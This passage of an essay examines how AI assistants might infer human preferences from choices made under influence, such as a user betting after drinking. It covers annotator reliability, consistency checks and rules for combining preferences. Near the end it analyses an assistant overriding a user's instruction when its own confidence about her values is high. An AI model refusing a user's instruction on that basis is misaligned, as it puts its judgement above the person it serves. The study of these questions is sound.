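| Learn a separate reward function | 2.2 sober, −1.4 drinking |

In training, weighting means multiplying each choice's contribution to the model's error by a number:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i$$

ℓ measures how badly the model predicts choice i, and w is the weight. Deleting a choice is the same as setting w to 0. Ghafouri and colleagues describe weighting as the softer option, because deletion can discard good evidence along with the bad. That makes sense if the label might be wrong, or if a choice made after two glasses of wine is still partly Dana's own. If the label is certain and her preferences differ between the two states, a gap of 1.2 describes neither state.

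Separate reward functions keep all the information, so a designer who later changes their mind about the wine can switch functions without collecting the data again. However, the assistant still has to select which function to act on, and dividing the data among many contexts leaves little for each. Six yes-or-no fields would create 64 possible contexts, so a hundred evenings would supply an average of fewer than two per context.

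One remedy is to learn one basic gap, plus an adjustment for each field. Dana's basic gap would be 2.2 and her adjustment for wine −3.6, and there might be another adjustment for Priya's presence. This needs seven numbers instead of 64. It assumes that the adjustments can simply be added together, so that wine changes Dana's gap by the same amount whether or not Priya is there. A designer should check this assumption wherever the data allow.

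### How well drinkers judge their own state

Dana would have to fill in most of her label herself. Tyszka, Macko and Stańczak (2015), in *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity*, tested 100 customers at a restaurant bar between 9 pm and midnight. The customers estimated their own blood alcohol by choosing one of six bands, then took a breath test. The estimates and the measurements correlated at 0.48, so people had a rough idea of how drunk they were.

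Each customer then drew from one of two urns for free drinks. The first held 30 coupons, 15 of them worth one drink. The second also held 30, an unknown number of them worth two drinks. Customers with more alcohol in their blood chose the second urn more often (p = 0.03). Their choices did not vary with their own estimates, so a dataset containing only the estimates would not have shown the pattern.

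The pattern may not be very reliable, because it appeared in men but not in women, and each person chose only once. The prize was also alcohol, which men may simply want more of after several drinks. These problems don't affect the correlation of 0.48, which matters more to anyone relying on self-reports.

People can also leave drinks unreported. In the three-month study with skin sensors, the sensors detected drinking in about twice as many patients as reported it. Those patients may have had more reason to hide their drinking than a chatbot's annotators do, unless the annotators expect to lose work by admitting it.

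If Dana reported a random half of her drinking evenings and the system deleted those, the other 15 would stay in the record as sober ones. Her inferred gap would be 1.2, the same as if the system had counted every drinking evening at half weight. If embarrassment made her leave out only evenings when she bet, she would have bet on all 15 hidden evenings and the gap would drop to 1.1.

### Labels from people who read the conversation

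There is no breath test for social influence, so a designer might ask other people to read what Priya said and label it. Researchers usually measure how well such labellers agree with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

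For *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), students labelled 4,000 film dialogues, with three students reading each one. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) extended the task to conversations among several people. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) distinguishes more finely between ways of manipulating information, and its labellers received a full packet of evidence about each case.

| Dataset | Human labellers | Kappa between them |
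|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Three students per dialogue | 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Five students per dialogue | 0.429 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Two people with the full evidence | 0.782 |

The first and third rows have similar rates of agreement, although their kappas differ. All three students agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 film dialogues, which implies that any two of them agreed about 82% of the time. The two people in the third row agreed 83% of the time. Their kappa is higher because they had more labels to choose from, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

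Some of the disagreement probably comes from missing facts. Wang and colleagues replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2", and a student who reads "After everything I've done for you?" in a short extract can't know what Person1 has done. Some of it comes from how *MentalManip* defines manipulation, as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Taken literally, this definition covers the bookmaker's accurate advert, and labellers will differ in how literally they take it. Keeping only the unanimous dialogues would hide the problem by removing 27% of the data, presumably the hardest cases.

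Language models were poor at this task in 2024. All three students had said that 899 of the dialogues weren't manipulative, but GPT-4 Turbo labelled 312 of those manipulative. Wang and colleagues noticed that such models often mistook swearing for manipulation. On a mixed test set, GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time, slightly less often than if it had labelled every dialogue manipulative.

*What People Choose Not to Say* reports a more recent and much better result. Its labels come from a group of GPT-based agents that check one another's work against the evidence. The labels matched a human labeller's in 86% of cases (kappa 0.819), slightly more often than a second person's did. The dataset keeps only labels that passed the system's own checks, which may have removed some difficult cases, and an assistant that overheard one remark from Priya would have no such evidence to check. Still,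 the work of reading conversations no longer looks like the main obstacle to labelling them. A harder problem is that PRISM contains choices without labels for outside influence, while *MentalManip* has labels for influence but no later choices that a system could reinterpret.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri's team looks for problems in the ratings themselves, which requires no context label. Their paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference sorts ratings into four types. The examples below come from 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart.

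| Type | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
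| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps still forming | Agreement with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The team would exclude or discount the first type, ask better questions to avoid the second, repair the task for the third and train on the fourth. The counts don't measure how common each type is in general, because the researchers selected cases where people contradicted themselves.

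The four proposed checks are asking the same question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing answers to related questions. In the *PluriHarms* data, people's scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

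The paper's best-known result uses another measure, the inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts.

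The appendix suggests that filtering annotators for consistency has a smaller effect than the 18.6% of flipped verdicts reported in the abstract. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure appears to count both. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, on which the verdict of a panel of five can easily change.

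A higher ratio can also reflect more careful thought. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a score of 80 will have a very low ratio. Someone who distinguishes between locking a phone and breaking into one will have a higher ratio, although she may have thought about privacy more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measures would produce a better reward model.

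### An annotator under constant influence

The checks detect changes in a person's answers, so an influence that never changes can pass all of them. Suppose Dana compares answers A and B in many sessions. She always prefers A when sober and B when she has been drinking. If she drinks before a share q of the sessions, the probability that two randomly chosen sessions give the same answer is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

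This score is 100% if Dana never drinks before a session or always does. It is 82% if she drinks before one session in ten or nine in ten, and 50% if she drinks before half of them. At 50%, Ghafouri's team would suspect that she has no real preference. A filter based on this score would keep Dana if she always drinks before sessions but drop her if she drinks before half of them.

The other checks don't help much. If wine gives Dana a steady taste for risk, she can favour the riskier answer however the designer words the question or orders the options, and on related questions too. Bob would also do very well on these checks once his belief in conspiracy theories had settled, because his answers would be consistent. The paper acknowledges a similar limit, since an annotator who always misreads "helpful" in the same way looks perfectly reliable.

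The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy at predicting preferences, wouldn't expose the problem either. Wu trained two models on a standard dataset after randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the smaller model's average margin between good and bad answers, and it took about 33% to do the same to the larger one. Yet the models' accuracy hardly changed. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random swaps at least partly cancel out, but Dana's drinking ratings all shift the model in the same direction, so it would learn them as part of what people want.

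### Changing how annotators answer

The rating task itself influences how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the points in a simple driving game and asked them to compare short clips of play. In a game of this kind, a van might lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose that in one clip the van moves three times away from the destination and collects a coin, for a total of −2. In the other, it moves three times towards the destination without arriving, for a total of −3. The first clip scores higher but the second shows better driving, so people who agree completely about the points can still prefer different clips.

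The researchers tried to push people towards one way of judging or the other:

- **Displaying a number.** Some people saw each clip's score, and others saw its regret, in the technical sense. Both groups (39 and 43 people) moved towards the number on their screen, compared with 42 people who saw neither.
- **Training.** Groups of ten learned to judge by score or by regret, and both groups did so in the same game. When other groups then moved to a new game, only the training on scores had a significant effect.
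- **Wording.** Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards scores. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had only nine people each.

Changing a few words on a screen produced the shifts. Because the researchers had taught everyone the points, they could attribute the shifts to how people answered instead of what they valued. Nobody knows a real annotator's reward function, so a learner could explain the same shift as a change in either one. This is the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

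The shifts were mostly useful. In most comparisons, the system learned to drive well more often when the researchers had pushed people towards the way of judging it was designed to assume, such as regret. The main exception was the group trained to judge by scores, as the system learned comparatively little from their answers. These ratings were influenced, but they were often better evidence of the underlying points than ratings from people left alone. A context label should therefore include the wording of the question and any training the annotator received, without treating either as a reason to discard the rating.

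### The labellers' own circumstances

Dana wrote the label "Tipsy, but I meant it". To use it, a designer has to know whether she was still tipsy when she wrote it. If she wrote it the next morning, perhaps with a headache and messages from Priya on her phone, those circumstances may need a label too, and so may the circumstances of whoever writes the second label.

Even practice at labelling influences people. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) followed people who labelled examples of social influence. They became faster and more confident, wrote more about the influencer's intentions and the likely consequences, and began to notice influence outside work. The researchers judged that the quality of these observations had improved. A designer who prefers the later labels relies on that judgement, because the annotators may also have absorbed the researchers' view of what counts as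 influence.

The consistency checks depend on similar judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues called a rating a non-attitude partly because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain it. A single researcher characterised the pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts and decided which prompt in each pair should count as more harmful. Most people would agree that "Hello" gave the annotator nothing to care about, but somebody still had to make that judgement. A commenter on the sequel to *Normative assumptions* pointed out that someone might simply enjoy being swayed by irrelevant numbers, which behaviour alone can't rule out.

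Using a language model to label Priya's remarks doesn't end the regress. Wu asked fifteen models, none of them current, to choose between two answers and then told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. But when the experimenter described the choice correctly and pressed the models to change it, the typical model changed its answer about 91% of the time. The labelling model might be just as sensitive to how someone asks.

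How much an annotator's state matters also depends on the annotator's job. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that researchers often leave this job unclear. Annotators might extend the designers' preferences to new cases, supply evidence, or have the authority to decide. If Dana is applying a company's guidelines, her drinking matters when it makes her apply them badly. If she is rating as a member of the public with a say in how chatbots behave, discarding her rating because she had been drinking is more like discarding a vote, and a designer would need a much stronger reason to do it.

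Some labels involve less judgement than others. We can check "two large glasses of wine" with a sensor and what Priya said with a recording, but no instrument can check "not really Dana's choice". Armstrong's proposal in the sequel relies on a similar difference. He would first train a system to recognise the emotions and stories about themselves that people care about most, and only then let it interpret their statements about what they value. He concedes that this still depends on humans answering questions, but thinks their answers are more useful for some distinctions than others. In Dana's case, a labeller could say whether she seemed ashamed or pleased after the bet before anyone asks whether the bet was a mistake.

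## Where the assumptions disagree and how to combine them

Even if every choice were labelled accurately, a designer would still need a rule for deciding which choices to keep. We can compare the candidate rules by applying each to six choices. Dana bets after drinking, Ruth changes jobs during her ten years on opioids, and Tom accepts invitations now that an antidepressant has lifted his depression. Mira, who joined the commune a year ago, gives it her wages. Nina took psilocybin once in a trial a year ago, has given £20 a week to charity ever since, and is glad of the change. Omar gave up meat last month because a friend convinced him with a sound argument. The records of Mira, Nina and Omar go back five years.

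The table uses one version of each rule:

- **Endorsement:** keep the choice if the person stands by it today (for Dana, the next morning).
- **Majority:** keep it if the person made it in the state that covers most of the record.
- **Baseline:** keep it only if the person would have made it without the influence.
- **Marker:** drop it if a blood test at the time would have found a mind-altering drug.
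- **Process:** drop it if somebody used deception or pressure to produce it.

| Choice | Endorsement | Majority | Baseline | Marker | Process | Common judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's bet | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Ruth's new job | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Tom's evenings out | Keep | Drop | Drop | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Nina's donations | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep |
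| Mira's wages | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Omar's diet | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The last column is a guess at what most people would think, and Nina's row is the least certain. Ruth's row would also be harder to fill in if the choice were an extra dose instead of a job.

The baseline rule treats every influenced episode as a manipulated one, so it drops all six choices, if we assume that Ruth wouldn't have changed jobs without the opioids. It matches common judgement only for Dana and Mira. The majority and marker rules each match common judgement in three cases. The endorsement rule fails to match it only for Mira, and the process rule only for Dana, who poured her own wine.

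No single rule always matches common judgement, because people rely on different facts in different cases. Dana and Tom each had a drug in their blood and were in the less common of their two states, and nobody deceived or pressured either of them, so a rule that looks only at the process can't separate them. People treat them differently mainly because Dana disowns her bet and Tom is glad he went out. Mira and Omar both changed because of other people and both stand by the result, so a rule that looks only at endorsement can't separate them. They differ in how those other people influenced them.

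Carroll and colleagues make a more general argument with Bob and Diana, whose cases are mathematically identical. Suppose a system could face either case, and it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure then gives the wrong result in at least one case. They accept that this is partly because the description leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and that someone could add it. But they doubt that anyone could do this for every situation a general assistant will encounter.

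### A rule that fits all six cases

If we drop a choice whenever it fails either the endorsement rule or the process rule, we get the common judgement in every row. But six cases are easy to fit, and most people would probably reverse the combined rule's results in two other cases. Alan, whose Parkinson's drug made him gamble, may stand by his gambling while he takes it, and nobody deceived him, so the rule keeps his bets. Tonya had decided on reflection to stay away from an abusive partner, and she did so after Irving used a manipulative tactic, so the rule drops her choice.

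A designer could add Alan and Tonya to the list and have a system learn the distinction from labelled examples. In the optimistic scenario in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), a few labels give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. The system reads a psychology paper and learns only that a human wrote it. Its categories fit the labelled cases but fail on others. A more intelligent system would have the same problem, because the labels don't determine the categories.

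A commenter on that post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Dana bets on 24 of 30 drinking evenings but approves of saving on all of them, the system could attribute the difference to bias. It might then need fewer labels. But the comparison assumes that preferences stay the same between acting and approving while biases vary, and Dana might approve of saving only because it sounds respectable.

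### When the methods come apart

Armstrong has a broader explanation of why the rules look more reliable than they are. He imagines a town with only two kinds of weather, sunny days and snowstorms. Temperature, air pressure, wind speed and cloud cover all distinguish the two, so the townspeople can use any of them in place of another until the first rainy day, when the measurements disagree.

Different methods of inferring a person's values usually agree in ordinary situations. When Dana buys her usual coffee, her choice, her stated preference, her lack of regret and her considered opinion all indicate that she wants it. Armstrong expects an AI system to take people into situations where these methods disagree. He thinks we should want it to, since a world without extreme poverty would be one such situation. He argues that by then it is too late to ask whether to follow regret or stated preferences,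 because the methods no longer correlate with each other and nobody has shown that any of them still tracks what people value. He concludes that we need a theory of what human values are before we can choose between the methods.

He adds that every method also fails in ordinary life if we apply it naively. For example, some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. We correct for such cases without effort, but nobody has written down the principle we use, so designers would have to patch each method by hand and then correct the patches too.

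A commenter objected that idealised reflection is different from the other methods because it relies on what people would conclude with much more time and knowledge, in an environment designed for thinking. Since their whole task would be to work out what human values are, the commenter saw no reason their answer wouldn't track those values. If they suspected a problem, they could isolate part of the process and examine it from outside. Armstrong replied that we can already name ways this could fail, such as social pressure within the group, or people becoming twisted in ways they no longer notice. He had thought of some of these problems himself and didn't trust idealised versions of other people to spot them in time. He would settle the questions about values now, while we understand the pressures on us, and leave technical problems to our wiser successors.

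The commenter is right that disagreement between everyday methods doesn't rule out idealised reflection, but somebody has to specify the ideal conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. It argues that this view has problems of circularity and indeterminacy, and questions whether it can supply an authoritative standard. Dana might reach one conclusion after a year of reflection with a financial adviser, and a different one after a year with friends who love the races. Choosing between those conclusions requires a judgement about which influences distort reflection, which is what the exclusion rule was for.

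### Four ways to combine rules on Dana's record

Without an agreed theory, a designer can still use several rules together. In Dana's original record, the gap is 2.2 if the rule keeps only the sober evenings, 0.8 if it keeps all evenings, and −1.4 if it keeps only the drinking evenings. The table shows the results of admitting only the rules that favour saving and of admitting all three.

| Method | Sober-only and keep-all | All three rules |
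|---|---|---|
| Drop an evening only if every rule drops it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drop an evening if any rule drops it | 2.2 | No estimate |
| Average the gaps with equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep only conclusions that hold under every rule | 0.8 to 2.2, saving first | −1.4 to 2.2, no ranking |

Dropping an evening only when every rule excludes it always gives the pooled number here, because the list includes keep-all, which excludes nothing. Dropping an evening when any rule excludes it works well if the rules mostly exclude the same evenings. But with all three rules, the sober-only rule excludes 30 evenings and the drinking-only rule excludes the other 70, so none remain.

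A weighted average always gives a number, but that number, like the pooled gap, may describe neither of Dana's states. If we average only the sober and drinking gaps, saving comes first as long as the drinking gap has less than about 61% of the weight.

If we keep only what every rule supports, we get a range, much as Bernheim does when someone's valuation of an object varies from $3 to $5. If the whole range is on one side of zero, it shows which option Dana prefers. With a range of 0.8 to 2.2, the assistant can tell that she prefers saving, though not by how much, so it can save the money. With a range of −1.4 to 2.2, it can't rank saving and betting, but it may still be able to rank other options. In the example where she could also lend the money to her brother, she ranked betting above lending whether or not she had been drinking, so the assistant can rule out lending.

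An assistant without a ranking still has to do something with the £20. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system almost never finds an unambiguously good action, its designers should ask whether to build it.

### The weights and the list are normative too

The second and third columns of the table differ only because of the drinking-only rule. Most designers would leave that rule out as absurd, but calling it absurd repeats the original judgement about alcohol, and many people would reverse that judgement in the version where Dana takes medication for social anxiety.

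Weights raise the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that people often cite in favour of adding up preferences. Suppose each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility and so does the system, and the system prefers any option that everyone prefers. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If we treat Dana's two states as two people, this means

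$$U = w_1 U_{\text{sober}} + w_2 U_{\text{drinking}}$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat each as equally likely. Equal weights give Dana a gap of 0.4, while weighting by evenings gives 1.1.

Even with equal weights, the average depends on the scale of each gap. Both of Dana's gaps assume that β, the reliability of her choices, is 1. If she chooses less reliably when drinking and β is really 0.5, the same 24 bets imply a gap of −2.8, and the equally weighted average changes from 0.4 to −0.3. Her behaviour cannot determine β separately from the size of the gap.

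The assistant could also multiply the parties' benefits instead of adding them, a method associated with the mathematician John Nash. Suppose sober Dana benefits in proportion to the money saved and drinking Dana in proportion to the money bet, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the assistant adds their weighted benefits, it saves the whole £20, because each pound saved counts for more than each pound bet. If it instead raises each benefit to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, it saves £14 and bets £6.

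People may prefer such compromises. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) studied how to combine the wishes of groups that want different things, as when a grant-making body divides its funds. The dominant approach has been utilitarian, but people strongly preferred the results of a contractualist method, based on what the parties could agree to. This result is some reason not to treat adding as the neutral default, but it is weaker evidence about Dana, because people who want to be fair to separate groups may not think they owe fairness to someone's drunk self.

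### Learning from a distorted choice or discarding a sincere one

How cautious a rule should be depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let d be the probability that a choice misrepresents the person, a the cost of learning from it if it does, and b the cost of discarding it if it doesn't. Dropping the choice has the lower expected cost when

$$d > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the designer should drop any choice that is more likely distorted than not. If discarding a sincere choice is three times as bad as keeping a distorted one, d, the probability that the choice is distorted, has to be above 75%. But d has to come from normative assumptions, and a and b depend on what the person values, so the formula only shows how to combine these judgements.

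Learning from distorted choices is the more familiar danger. An assistant that treats Dana's choices on evenings when she drinks as evidence of what she wants may place bets she will regret, and one that learns from Mira's choices helps the commune take her wages. Learning from such choices also rewards whoever influenced them, since a betting company that gets Dana to bet tonight also teaches her assistant to bet tomorrow.

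Discarding sincere choices does damage that is harder to see. Suppose Dana really thinks a bet is part of a good night out. Under the sober-only rule, she can't show this by betting more often, because the system discards each new bet for the same reason. If she drinks on 90 evenings out of 100, the system has only ten evenings to learn from and will probably fill the gaps with data about other people. Someone like Ruth, who takes opioids every day, could end up with an assistant that follows the average person's preferences instead of hers.

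An exclusion rule can also make the assistant less willing to obey. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows that the person is irrational, has less incentive to defer to them. Suppose Dana has been drinking and tells her assistant to bet. Let p be the assistant's confidence, before she spoke, that she values saving more, and r the probability that her instructions match her values when she has been drinking. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, an assistant using Bayes' rule overrides her whenever p is greater than r. With p at 0.7 and r at 0.8, it places the bet. The exclusion rule tends to raise p, because only the sober evenings remain, and a designer who distrusts what Dana says when she has been drinking will also lower r. If p rises to 0.9 and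 r falls to 0.5, the assistant refuses to bet.

Bernheim argues for deferring to people about their own well-being because it is their life and only they have direct access to how it feels. He argues that behavioural economics has shown that people misjudge which options lead to the outcomes they want, but not that they want the wrong outcomes. An analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much merely disagrees with her. On this view, Dana does not have to justify a love of small bets.

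Rules can exclude unpopular opinions without referring to them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people rated harmful prompts, though small effects remain possible. Filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not remove one social group, then, but it would remove many of the more permissive ratings, because those raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. The researchers say that whose judgements count as human values is a political question.

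Keeping everyone's ratings isn't neutral either. Tan and colleagues point out that if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, counting everyone equally lets them outvote the few who do. They consider giving priority to the people a harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. This would help with prompts that insult a particular group, but it wouldn't settle whose ratings should get priority on advice about drugs, since drug users and their families could both claim to be the most affected.

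A designer can at least check whether their judgement rests on disapproval. Suppose Mira slept four hours a night under the same pressure but gave her wages to a children's hospital. If the designer would now keep her payments, the objection was to the commune and not to how it persuaded her. Studies of the "true self" suggest that many people would fail this check without realising it.

### Who sets the rule

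Dana has the strongest claim to set the rule, for the reasons Bernheim gives. She could choose from a short list that gives examples of what her assistant would do under each rule. Wu recommends methods that make people state their criteria before they commit to an answer, which would make it harder for Dana to invent a justification afterwards. But Dana has to choose in one of her two states of mind, and she would choose a different rule in each. Mira would choose whatever rule the commune recommended.

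Developers set the rule if nobody else does. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a summary of Armstrong's research programme, leaves most of the inference to the AI system but makes humans responsible for building in the right assumptions and the method of combining preferences. Developers have the expertise for this, but some also have a stake in the result. For example, a company that earns a commission on bets shouldn't be the one to decide that drunken bets count in full.

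Legislators have more authority to settle such conflicts, but they work with broad categories. The EU's ban on manipulative systems applies to what companies do to people, and doesn't determine which of Dana's choices her assistant should learn from. Laws on mental capacity come closer to doing that. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must presume that an adult can make a decision until someone establishes that she can't, and an unwise decision isn't enough. A similar presumption for value learning would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to discard a choice. It would protect Ruth, and probably Mira's commune.

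Tan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the standards for its role. For an assistant like Dana's, this suggests dividing the job among legislators, developers and users. Legislators could require developers to disclose their exclusion rules and forbid them to discard all of a person's choices merely because she uses a drug. Developers could supply a default, which users could change. That seems fairer than leaving the whole job to one group, though the developer would still have to decide whether to accept a change that Dana makes at midnight.
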